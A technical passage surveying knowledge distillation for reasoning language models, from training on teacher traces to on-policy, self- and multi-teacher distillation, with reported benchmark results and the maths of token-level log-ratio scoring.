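Training on a teacher's written reasoning raises scores, whether or not it counts as process supervision. *TraceForge* mentions two early examples. *Distilling Step-by-Step* gave small task-specific models a teacher's rationales as an extra training target, and Orca learned from larger models' explanations. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. This doesn't make distillation cheaper overall, since someone first had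 to train the much larger teacher by reinforcement learning.

A student may not need many traces. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's traces raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well. Such a small change probably adds little new mathematics and teaches the model to use knowledge it already has in longer, more careful solutions.

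Guha, Marten and colleagues (*OpenThoughts*, 2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter when building such a dataset. In each, they produced 31,600 examples with a different recipe and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on them. Sampling up to 16 solutions per question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the target benchmarks, much as Cho and Hariharan found with image classifiers. None of the answer filters they tried significantly improved the student.

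The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The student trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7% and DeepSeek's model scored 33.2%.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

If wrong answers in the training data do so little harm, students may not be learning the correctness of individual steps at all. To test this, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways and trained a separate copy of the 32-billion-parameter student on each damaged version. For the experiment on wrong answers, they instead used the same number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

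| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
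| All steps affected by insertions from elsewhere | 44.5 |

The student still improved after training on solutions with 70% of the digits randomly replaced. Such replacements can produce lines like "1 + 1 = 3", and a step grader would fail most solutions that contained them. Shuffling the steps left each one intact but removed the whole gain. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that students learn the structure of long reasoning, meaning when to check a result, abandon an approach or try another.

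The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates the result. Correct traces raised the average by 9.6 points and traces with 70% random digits raised it by 5.3, so randomising those digits removed nearly half the benefit. When every digit was random, the student's performance collapsed. A large model that already knows arithmetic can also tolerate errors that might mislead a weaker one. Still, the experiment supports the view that copying written reasoning is a limited form of process supervision, because it mainly teaches the student how to organise a solution and teaches much less about whether each line is true.

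Correct steps and correct answers were also only loosely connected in other experiments. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that in question-answering experiments with rule-generated traces, correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. Training on R1's long traces gave the best accuracy, but people rated those traces the hardest to interpret.

### Right answers with worse reasoning

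A student model can copy the style of a good answer more easily than the knowledge behind it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best students' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the students also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model, and 98% of their answers sounded authoritative.

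The imitation models' factual knowledge got worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions raised the score to 27. Imitation therefore worked when the examples covered the task, while broad imitation mostly transferred style. The models were small by current standards and copied conversations rather than long reasoning traces, so the result doesn't contradict the later gains in mathematics.

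Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found a related problem in the traces themselves. They had a teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, write two solutions to each of 10,178 questions from American medical licensing exams, then trained a student, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, on those solutions. They gave a separate model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the answer key and the student's steps one at a time. It marked factual errors in each step, under instructions to ignore tone and fluency.

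| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (vote among 64 attempts) | 74.7% | 84.1% | |
| Steps containing a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| The same, where both versions of the student answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | |

The last row matters most for process supervision because it shows that filtering the student's solutions by answer wouldn't remove the extra errors. In one example, both versions of the student choose the right option, but the distilled one confuses the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. The percentages depend on the judge, and a step counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong. But the increase is well supported, since two clinical experts marked 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and each found a rise of about 13 points.

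The votes suggest how distillation could improve the student's answers more than its reasoning. Distillation corrected 159 wrong answers and made 40 right answers wrong. In 123 of the 159 corrected cases, the right option had already been the student's second choice. The student needs only a small shift in probability to choose that option more often, but it needs medical knowledge it may not have to write a true explanation.

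Part of the rise in errors came from reasoning the teacher wrote after seeing the answer. Jiang and colleagues used this method when the teacher couldn't produce enough correct solutions to a question. These traces made up only 4.3% of the total, but removing them cut the rise in errors from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a 500-question sample. Explanations written to fit a known answer seem to be especially poor examples to copy.

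The effect has limits. On school science questions with short explanations, the error rate hardly changed. On the medical questions, Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, improved in both answers and steps. The danger is greatest when a student can imitate expert explanations but can't get the details right, in a subject where the answer is weak evidence of how sound the reasoning is.

### Leaving the teacher's path

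The other main weakness of copying, shared by all off-policy training, is that the student trains on the teacher's text but has to continue from its own text when it is used. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias" and the build-up of mistakes it can cause "compounding error".

The worst-case limit of εT² described by Song and Zheng comes from counting the steps that a slip can spoil. If the student has a probability ε of slipping at each of T steps, and a slip can spoil every later step, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about ε × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1], or roughly εT²/2. In long reasoning, the student will almost certainly depart from the teacher's path at some point. With one slip per 1,000 tokens on average, a 10,000-token solution has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. The result therefore depends on whether the student can recover from its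 slips.

Long traces help here because they include failed attempts and corrections. Li, Cao and colleagues found that student models trained only on the final write-ups did worse than the original model. This may be because the write-ups, though correct, left out the failed attempts. However, the corrections in a trace are for the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student will make different ones.

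Theory gives reasons both for and against worrying. In the work that Di and colleagues review, imitation with the standard logarithmic loss has good guarantees if the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly, but a small student usually can't. Another result is that when the teacher makes random errors, learning from fixed examples can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A student that gets feedback on its own attempts needs far fewer, provided that the pattern of errors is known. An older remedy, DAgger, has the expert show what to do in the situations the learner reached. This solves the mismatch directly, but requires the student to produce its own text during training.

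### Traces a small student can use

Some traces are too hard for small students to copy. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared short solutions from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model with long ones from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same family. On MATH-500, students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned more from the short solutions. Only a 7-billion-parameter student did slightly better with the long ones.

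The problem depends on the student's training as well as its size. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that it is worse for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and usually milder for models specialised in mathematics. This fits Busbridge and colleagues' view that a capacity gap is a gap in ability to learn, which may come from missing knowledge as well as from too few parameters.

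One remedy is to choose traces to suit the student. Lan and colleagues create teachers of intermediate style by averaging the parameters of the ordinary model and the reasoning model in different proportions. Students usually learned best from a teacher somewhere between the two. For each question, the method discards solutions with wrong answers and scores the rest using the student's surprisal at each token:

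S_i = −log q(r_i | x, r_<i)

Here r_i is the i-th token of the trace. Its surprisal is the amount it would add to the fine-tuning loss, so less probable tokens have higher surprisal. The score favours traces with an intermediate level of surprisal, because a trace with no surprising tokens would teach the student nothing and one full of them may be too difficult.

REDIST, a method from Li, Shi and colleagues, starts from the student's own attempts. A stronger model revises the attempts that reached the right answer and repairs those that didn't. A frozen copy of the student is then given each version, and the method keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and also tested it on two similar sets it hadn't trained on.

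| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| Best competing way of rewriting traces | 57.9% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| REDIST | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |

On the task itself, training on answers alone worked much better than training on unedited traces, but it slightly hurt performance elsewhere. Good traces helped on all three. This suggests that traces are valuable mainly because they teach a method the student can use on other questions, a benefit that a test on the original task can miss. REDIST's lead over the best competing method is clear only on 2Wiki.

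Plain traces may be weak partly because the loss gives little weight to the answer. In a 500-token solution with a 5-token answer, the answer accounts for 1% of the training signal. REDIST adds a separate loss for the answer with a weight of 0.15, which raises that share to about 16%.

None of this checks the steps in a trace. Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a reader model may recover the answer from a trace with a false step, since it also has the question and the passages. Their repair stage shows the stronger model the correct answer, and the most harmful traces in the medical study were also generated that way. Having source passages to check against should make invented reasoning less likely, but only an audit of the student's steps could confirm that.

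### A target distribution for each step

A developer can also keep the reference traces and change what the student learns from them. In ordinary copying, the teacher's exact word counts as the only right one, although another might work as well. In *SAPD*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce step-aligned privileged distillation, which replaces that single word with a soft label.

The teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training. The method works as follows:

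1. It splits a reference solution into steps.
2. At each token, the student predicts what comes next from the problem and the reference text so far.
3. The frozen copy makes the same prediction, but it also has the whole of the current step in front of it.
4. Training lowers the forward KL between the two predictions.

The extra material is called privileged information because the student won't have it after training. One reference solution uses the word "larger" to compare 256 with 64. There, the frozen copy gives "larger" a probability of 0.395 and "bigger" 0.251, but "less" only 0.000007. Where the solution needs a "greater than" sign, the copy gives that sign almost all the probability. Label smoothing, by contrast, gives the reference token 0.9 in both places and gives "bigger" and "less" the same probability.

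Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematical traces from the OpenThoughts project. The mathematics score is the average over two years of the AIME and another competition, with 12 attempts per problem. The coding score shows how much of its coding ability the model kept after training on mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.11% | 56.75% | |
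| Copying the traces | 44.54% | 53.96% | |
| Copying with label smoothing | 46.67% | 55.27% | |
| GRPO with answer checks | 46.76% | 57.21% | 22.0 minutes |
| Self-distillation on the student's own text | 47.50% | 56.90% | 19.2 minutes |
| Step-aligned distillation | 47.87% | 56.68% | 9.9 minutes |

Plain copying made this model worse at mathematics and coding. Step-aligned distillation avoided nearly all the loss in coding and improved mathematics a little, and it took about half as long as the methods that generate new text. Giving the frozen copy the full solution throughout lowered the mathematics score to 45.00%, and giving it the wrong step from the same solution lowered it to 45.65%, so matching the extra information to the current step seems to help.

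The gains are small. Out of 1,080 attempts at the three competitions' 90 problems, the method got 4 more right than self-distillation and 19 more than the untrained model. The researchers also used these same tests to pick each method's best checkpoint. The evidence for the time saving and the advantage over plain copying is stronger than the evidence that the method ranks first in mathematics.

Despite its name, the method doesn't check whether a step is correct. The frozen copy's probabilities depend on the reference solution, so if that solution contained "24 − 15 = 12", the target would probably put most of its weight on 12. The student also still trains only on reference text, so its errors can compound when it has to continue from its own text.

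## How does a teacher grade a student's own output token by token?

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution and the teacher uses its probabilities to score each token. Training the student on its own text removes the mismatch that causes errors to compound.

### From probabilities to rewards

A round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes an output for each prompt, and the training program records q, the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
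2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's output and computes p, the probability it would have given to each of those tokens in the same place. The teacher writes nothing.
3. The program computes the log-ratio for each token, A = log p − log q.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive log-ratio more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. The updated student then writes the next batch.

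The log-ratio serves as the token's advantage, replacing the single number that GRPO gives to every token of an attempt. With natural logarithms, three tokens might score as follows:

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 | Much less probable |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | More probable |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 | Almost no change |

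The first token could be the "12" in the baker's "24 − 15 = 12". The second could belong to a correct step that the student was unsure about. The third is a routine token that the models agree on.

Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the log-ratio equals −KL(student || teacher). Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that following the log-ratio lowers the reverse KL:

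∇KL(q || p) = −Σ_v q(v) × (log p(v) − log q(v)) × ∇log q(v)

The sum is an average over the student's own choices of token v, so a program can estimate it from the one token the student wrote. Subtracting log q keeps the student from losing the variety in the teacher's distribution. If the reward were log p alone, the student would do best by always writing the token the teacher rates most probable.

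This formula takes the preceding text as fixed, so it leaves out how a token changes what comes later. Thinking Machines also give each token credit only for its own log-ratio, because counting later ones, though more correct mathematically, didn't improve their results. Scoring tokens this way also lets the program grade an unfinished output. The teacher needs only one pass over the text, and the smaller model does the slow work of generating it.

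In one example, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin the phrases leading the student astray.

### From DAgger to language models

The idea of correcting a learner in situations it has reached itself comes from DAgger, by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell. Two papers from 2023 applied it to language models. MiniLLM, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, trains the student to lower the reverse KL on its own outputs. GKD (generalised knowledge distillation), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, lets a developer choose how much of the text comes from the student and which divergence to use. Hugging Face's training library offers both as settings, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

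The version from Thinking Machines needs little new code. Many reinforcement-learning programs already penalise a model for drifting from a reference model, and replacing that reference model with the teacher can be a one-line change.

### One token, a few tokens or the whole vocabulary

The teacher produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but the log-ratio uses only one of them. Suppose that after "24 − 15 =" the models have three options:

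| | "12" | "9" | "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Teacher | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Log-ratio | −2.30 | +0.97 | −0.92 |

The sampled-token version uses only the column for the token the student wrote. Its score is −2.30 in 60% of cases, +0.97 in 35% and −0.92 in 5%, averaging −1.09. If the student writes "12", the update makes "12" less probable and pushes up the other tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities for them. The teacher's strong preference for "9" has no effect on that update.

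The full-vocabulary version computes the reverse KL, 1.09, from all the columns. It directly raises the probability of "9", whichever token the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports choosing the full vocabulary because sampled-token estimates take little compute but are noisy and often make training unstable.

Storing the teacher's logits for every position of every output would take too much space, because DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last layer and recomputes the logits when it needs them. In the larger of its two models, that layer produces 7,168 numbers per position, about 18 times fewer than the full set of logits.

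A top-k version keeps only the most probable tokens. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, uses the teacher's top 32 and groups the rest into one category:

loss = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ) + (1 − m_T) log( (1 − m_T) / (1 − m_S) )

The sum covers the 32 tokens, and m_T and m_S are the total probabilities that the teacher and student assign to those tokens. This is forward KL, measured on the student's own text. Without the second term, the student could lower its loss by giving the other tokens zero probability, even if the teacher sometimes uses them.

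Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, compared the full-vocabulary and sampled-token versions on a 4-billion-parameter model, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The full-vocabulary version scored 84.1% on the 2025 AIME, against 82.1% for the sampled-token version, and 60.0% against 57.3% on another competition. Each gap is less than one problem in a 30-problem exam, so stability is a stronger argument for using the full vocabulary than accuracy is.

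### Qwen3 and the comparison with reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence for the method comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. For its smaller models, the team first fine-tuned the student on text from larger Qwen3 models, then had the student write its own answers and trained it to match a teacher's logits on those answers. To measure the effect of the second phase, the team continued training an 8-billion-parameter student from the end of the first phase in two ways, using only mathematics and coding questions.

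| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. But that count excludes the student's training before this checkpoint and the training of the larger teacher, which partly used reinforcement learning.

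*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the teacher's own training matters. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter student directly with GRPO on a limited set of problems with checkable answers gave 75.9% on MATH. Using those problems to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher by reinforcement learning, and then distilling it into the student, gave 79.3%. Distilling the same teacher without first giving it reinforcement learning produced a worse student than GRPO did. Reinforcement learning was therefore still needed to find the better behaviour, and it was more effective in the larger model.

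*What Shared Prefixes Hide* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compared the main training methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 13.2% to 20.8% with fine-tuning, 21.5% with off-policy distillation, 22.5% with GRPO and 28.3% with on-policy distillation.

The Qwen team also argues that distillation expands what the student can do. With 64 attempts per problem, the distilled student solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME and 86.7% of the 2025 one, up from 90.0% and 83.3%, while reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. Each gain is a single problem on a 30-problem exam. Cui and colleagues found no such expansion in two other pairs of models. After up to 1,024 attempts and a manual check, the original student had solved every problem the distilled one could. But their teachers came from the same original model as the student, and may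 have had less to add than Qwen's much larger ones.

### The Thinking Machines experiments

In October 2025, Thinking Machines tried to replicate the Qwen result with a simpler procedure. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts examples, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 training steps, using about 77,000 prompts.

They put the saving over further fine-tuning at 9 to 30 times. The computation, in floating-point operations, was:

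| From 60% to 70% | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

If the teacher's solutions already exist, fine-tuning uses only the student's share of the compute and the saving is about 9 times, rising to about 30 times if the teacher has to write them first. But nobody ran the fine-tuning baseline. Thinking Machines extended the earlier trend and estimated that fine-tuning would reach 70% at around 2 million prompts. They consider this optimistic for fine-tuning because the trend might have stalled, which would make the real saving larger. A better dataset could make it smaller.

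In the second experiment, the teacher and student were the same size. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The student matched the teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation, because it also worked with shorter outputs and smaller batches. It is faster because the student learns only the final strategy and skips the unsuccessful ones explored during reinforcement learning.

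They then repeated this with a single prompt, which asked for the limit of √x (∛(x+1) − ∛(x−1)) as x goes to infinity. The student wrote 256 solutions in each of 20 steps, for a total of 5,120, and approximately matched the teacher's AIME score. Repeating one problem under reinforcement learning often leads a model to memorise the answer. In distillation, each new attempt produces slightly different partial solutions, and the teacher's probabilities provide a target for the next token in all of them, so one problem can teach a general way of solving problems.

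In the last experiment, Qwen3-8B learned the contents of the company's internal documents but became worse at following instructions. To restore that ability, Thinking Machines then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the changed model, using ordinary chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
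| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost ability without erasing the new knowledge, and the score on the documents rose by five points. A developer could alternate between teaching a model new facts and distilling from its earlier version to restore the abilities it lost.

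### How much does one output teach?

Thinking Machines attributes the speed of on-policy distillation to the amount of information in the teacher's feedback. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, however long the output is, and it carries a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. If a student succeeds once in 100 attempts, the grade carries 0.08 bits on average. A teacher returns a number for each of the N tokens, so the information can grow in proportion to N. In Thinking Machines' notation, a student learns O(1) bits per episode (one complete attempt) from reinforcement learning and O(N) from distillation.

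The argument explains why distillation should be faster, but not how much faster. Outputs in this kind of training are thousands of tokens long, but the student learned only 7 to 10 times faster per step, so many of the scores must add little.

Lin and colleagues measured how uneven they are. In the sampled-token version, the push on a token's own logit has size

|log p − log q| × (1 − q)

For the wrong "12", with student and teacher probabilities of 0.60 and 0.06, the push is 2.30 × 0.40 = 0.92. If the student gives a token 0.999 and the teacher gives it 0.50, the push is only about 0.0007. A student that is almost certain of a mistake therefore gets hardly any correction. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the models agreed on about three-quarters of all tokens or the student was very confident and the teacher less so. These tokens supplied less than 0.5% of the training signal.

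Some of those tokens were useful. During the update, Lin and colleagues hid random stretches of the student's earlier reasoning from the student but not from the teacher. This made the student's predictions less certain and the corrections stronger, and the student's average on the six mathematics tests rose from 28.3% to 32.8%.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

A developer without a stronger model can use the student as its own teacher by showing one copy the solution. This is self-distillation with privileged information. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the student receives only the problem x and writes an attempt ŷ. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that receives the problem, a reference solution y* and the student's attempt so far. The loss for one attempt is

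L = (1/|ŷ|) × Σ_n D( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ_<n) || p_S(· | x, ŷ_<n) )

Here p_T and p_S are the probabilities with and without the solution, and D measures the distance between them over the whole vocabulary. The main experiments use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. In the baker's problem, a copy that has just been given "24 − 15 = 9" should assign "12" a low probability, even if the same model would have made that mistake without the solution. The student trains on its own text, not on the reference text as in the step-aligned method of Wang, Liu and colleagues.

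The table shows average scores on four competition-level mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 28.0% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 30.5% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Self-distillation | 30.0% | 50.4% | 52.2% |

The larger models gain about two points and the smallest gains about one. Zhao and colleagues think the smallest model may be too weak to make good use of the solution. The scores for self-distillation and GRPO are too close to rank the two methods, particularly because each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the tests.

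The saving in computation is much clearer. Self-distillation used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each. On the 4-billion-parameter model, self-distillation performed similarly to GRPO with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens. However, the teacher's prompts accidentally included Qwen3's format for extended reasoning and the student's didn't, so part of what the student learned may have been the teacher's style.

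Jonas Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use feedback from the task environment as the privileged information, instead of a solution. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation to teach a model new tasks one after another.

### Several specialists, one student

Developers also use on-policy distillation to combine several models into one. When a single model is trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, improving at one often makes it worse at another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect. Xiaomi instead trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or web search, and then distils them all into one student. Each prompt has a domain label, and the specialist for that domain scores the student's answer.

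MiMo-V2-Flash adds a reward for the final result to the sampled-token score:

A = log p − log q + α × A_outcome

A_outcome is an ordinary GRPO-style advantage and α sets its weight, so the student can still improve where the teacher's preferences would hold it back. Four of Xiaomi's twelve comparisons show the range of results:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
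| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests, mostly by less than a point. But Xiaomi's claim that the method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains" is too strong. On BrowseComp, the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. In creative writing, the student did worse than its own earlier version, which was the best teacher in that domain.

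*GLM-5* (2026) describes a related use by the Chinese company Zhipu, which trained one model in successive stages and found that later stages eroded skills from earlier ones. In a final stage, Zhipu used the last checkpoint from each earlier stage as a teacher, much as Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B. Computing the log-ratio doesn't require a group of attempts, as computing GRPO's advantage does, so one attempt per prompt was enough.

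DeepSeek-V4 went further and replaced its combined reinforcement-learning stage entirely. More than ten specialists, each trained by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, teach one student through a weighted sum:

L = Σ_i w_i × KL(student || expert_i)

More recent models follow the same pattern, including those in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use.

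| Model | Teachers | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, smaller models | A larger Qwen3 model | KL on the logits |
| *GLM-5* | Its own earlier checkpoints | Sampled token |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | One specialist per domain | Sampled token, plus outcome reward |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten specialists | Full vocabulary, reverse KL |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Full vocabulary, reverse KL |
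| *Motif 3* | Seven specialists | Sampled token |
| *Micius-Flash* | Four specialists | Top 32 tokens, forward KL |
| Beam | Two specialists | Full vocabulary, reverse KL |

Meta uses the method in a more traditional way, to distill the large model Muse Spark into a smaller one for personal devices. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), doing this before reinforcement learning consistently gave better final results than going straight from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

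Sending each prompt to one teacher limits computation, because the number of scored tokens doesn't grow with the number of teachers. Fitting the teachers in memory is harder. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each, so its developers keep one on the graphics processors at a time and swap in the others from ordinary memory. Choosing a teacher by a single label can also be too crude for a task that needs both coding and physics, such as writing a program to solve a physics problem. *SMOPD* (2026) instead averages the teachers' distributions, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) sets each teacher's weight separately at every token.

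The student also needs a suitable starting point, since a teacher can only score what the student writes. Developers can create one by averaging the specialists' parameters. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), teachers continued a merged student's text more successfully than a fine-tuned student's, even when the merged student was no better on its own. For areas that no specialist covers, developers can add an earlier version of the student as another teacher. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that Nvidia did this with Nemotron 3 Ultra to prevent forgetting.

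It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the student writing the text. *Branch and Consolidate* cites evidence that fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain when the specialists are still close to the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched the on-policy method, and averaging parameters alone gave most of the improvement. These results make sense for specialists that began as copies of the student, because their text is already similar to the student's. The case for on-policy training is stronger when the teacher writes very differently than the student does.

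### Adding pictures

On-policy distillation needs little change for vision-language models. The picture becomes part of the prompt for both models, and the teacher scores the words the student writes about it. If the student calls the side next to a marked angle "opposite", a teacher that reads the diagram correctly gives that word a low probability, as it does the "12" in a faulty subtraction.

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) applies Qwen3's two phases to its smaller vision-language models. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the later MiMo-V2.5 was the first natively multimodal model publicly reported to be trained with several teachers. One of them is a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student close to its existing behavior on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

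*M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) describes an open recipe that distils three specialists at a time into one student, with all the models starting from Qwen3.5-9B. The teacher returns its top-k probabilities, and training uses no reward for correct answers. Two safeguards limit the damage from bad scores. Training ignores any token whose loss exceeds 10, so a single extreme disagreement can't dominate the update. It also ignores any output that reaches 16,384 tokens without finishing, because the teacher's scores on cut-off text would push the student towards text that no finished answer contains. Cui and colleagues tested a similar rule on a text-only pair of models whose training had collapsed into long, repetitive answers, and it raised average accuracy by about three points.

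## Does the teacher's token score measure good reasoning or likeness to the teacher?

The token score measures likeness to the teacher. When the teacher gives the baker's wrong "12" a low probability, the score can seem to mark the subtraction as a mistake, but it is calculated without checking what 24 − 15 equals. How well the score also measures reasoning depends on what makes the teacher differ from the student. Experiments from 2026 found that likeness to the teacher and good reasoning are related on average, but only loosely at any single token.

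### Distillation as reinforcement learning

Let p be the student's distribution, q the teacher's, and ref that of any third model, called the reference. Adding and subtracting log ref inside the reverse KL gives

KL(p || q) = KL(p || ref) − E_p[log q − log ref]

where E_p is an average over the student's own choices. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, use this identity to put a teacher's preferences and an answer check on a common scale. The term log q − log ref is the implicit reward. Lowering the distance to the teacher is the same as raising the average implicit reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the reference. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has exactly this form, except that a grader supplies the reward.

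Suppose that after "24 − 15 =" the untrained student gives probabilities of 0.60 to "12", 0.35 to "9" and 0.05 to "8", and that training has moved them to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The teacher's probabilities are 0.06, 0.92 and 0.02. With the untrained student as the reference, the implicit rewards are −2.30, +0.97 and −0.92. The trained student's average reward is −0.11, and its distance from the reference is 0.19. Subtracting the average reward from that distance gives its distance from the teacher, 0.19 − (−0.11) = 0.30.

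The identity holds for any teacher and any reference, even a teacher that is always wrong, so calling the log-ratio a reward doesn't show that it rewards anything useful.

### When the reward means something

The log-ratio has a real meaning if reinforcement learning turned the reference into the teacher. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, set out the argument. Suppose training maximises the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The best possible model then gives each answer y the probability

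π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log π(y) − log ref(y) = r(y) / β − log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so the log-ratio ranks the answers in the same order as the original reward. For example, if the reference model is right 20% of the time, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.5, then the best model is right 65% of the time. The log-ratio is +1.18 for a right answer and −0.82 for a wrong one. The difference between them is 2, which is the difference in reward divided by β.

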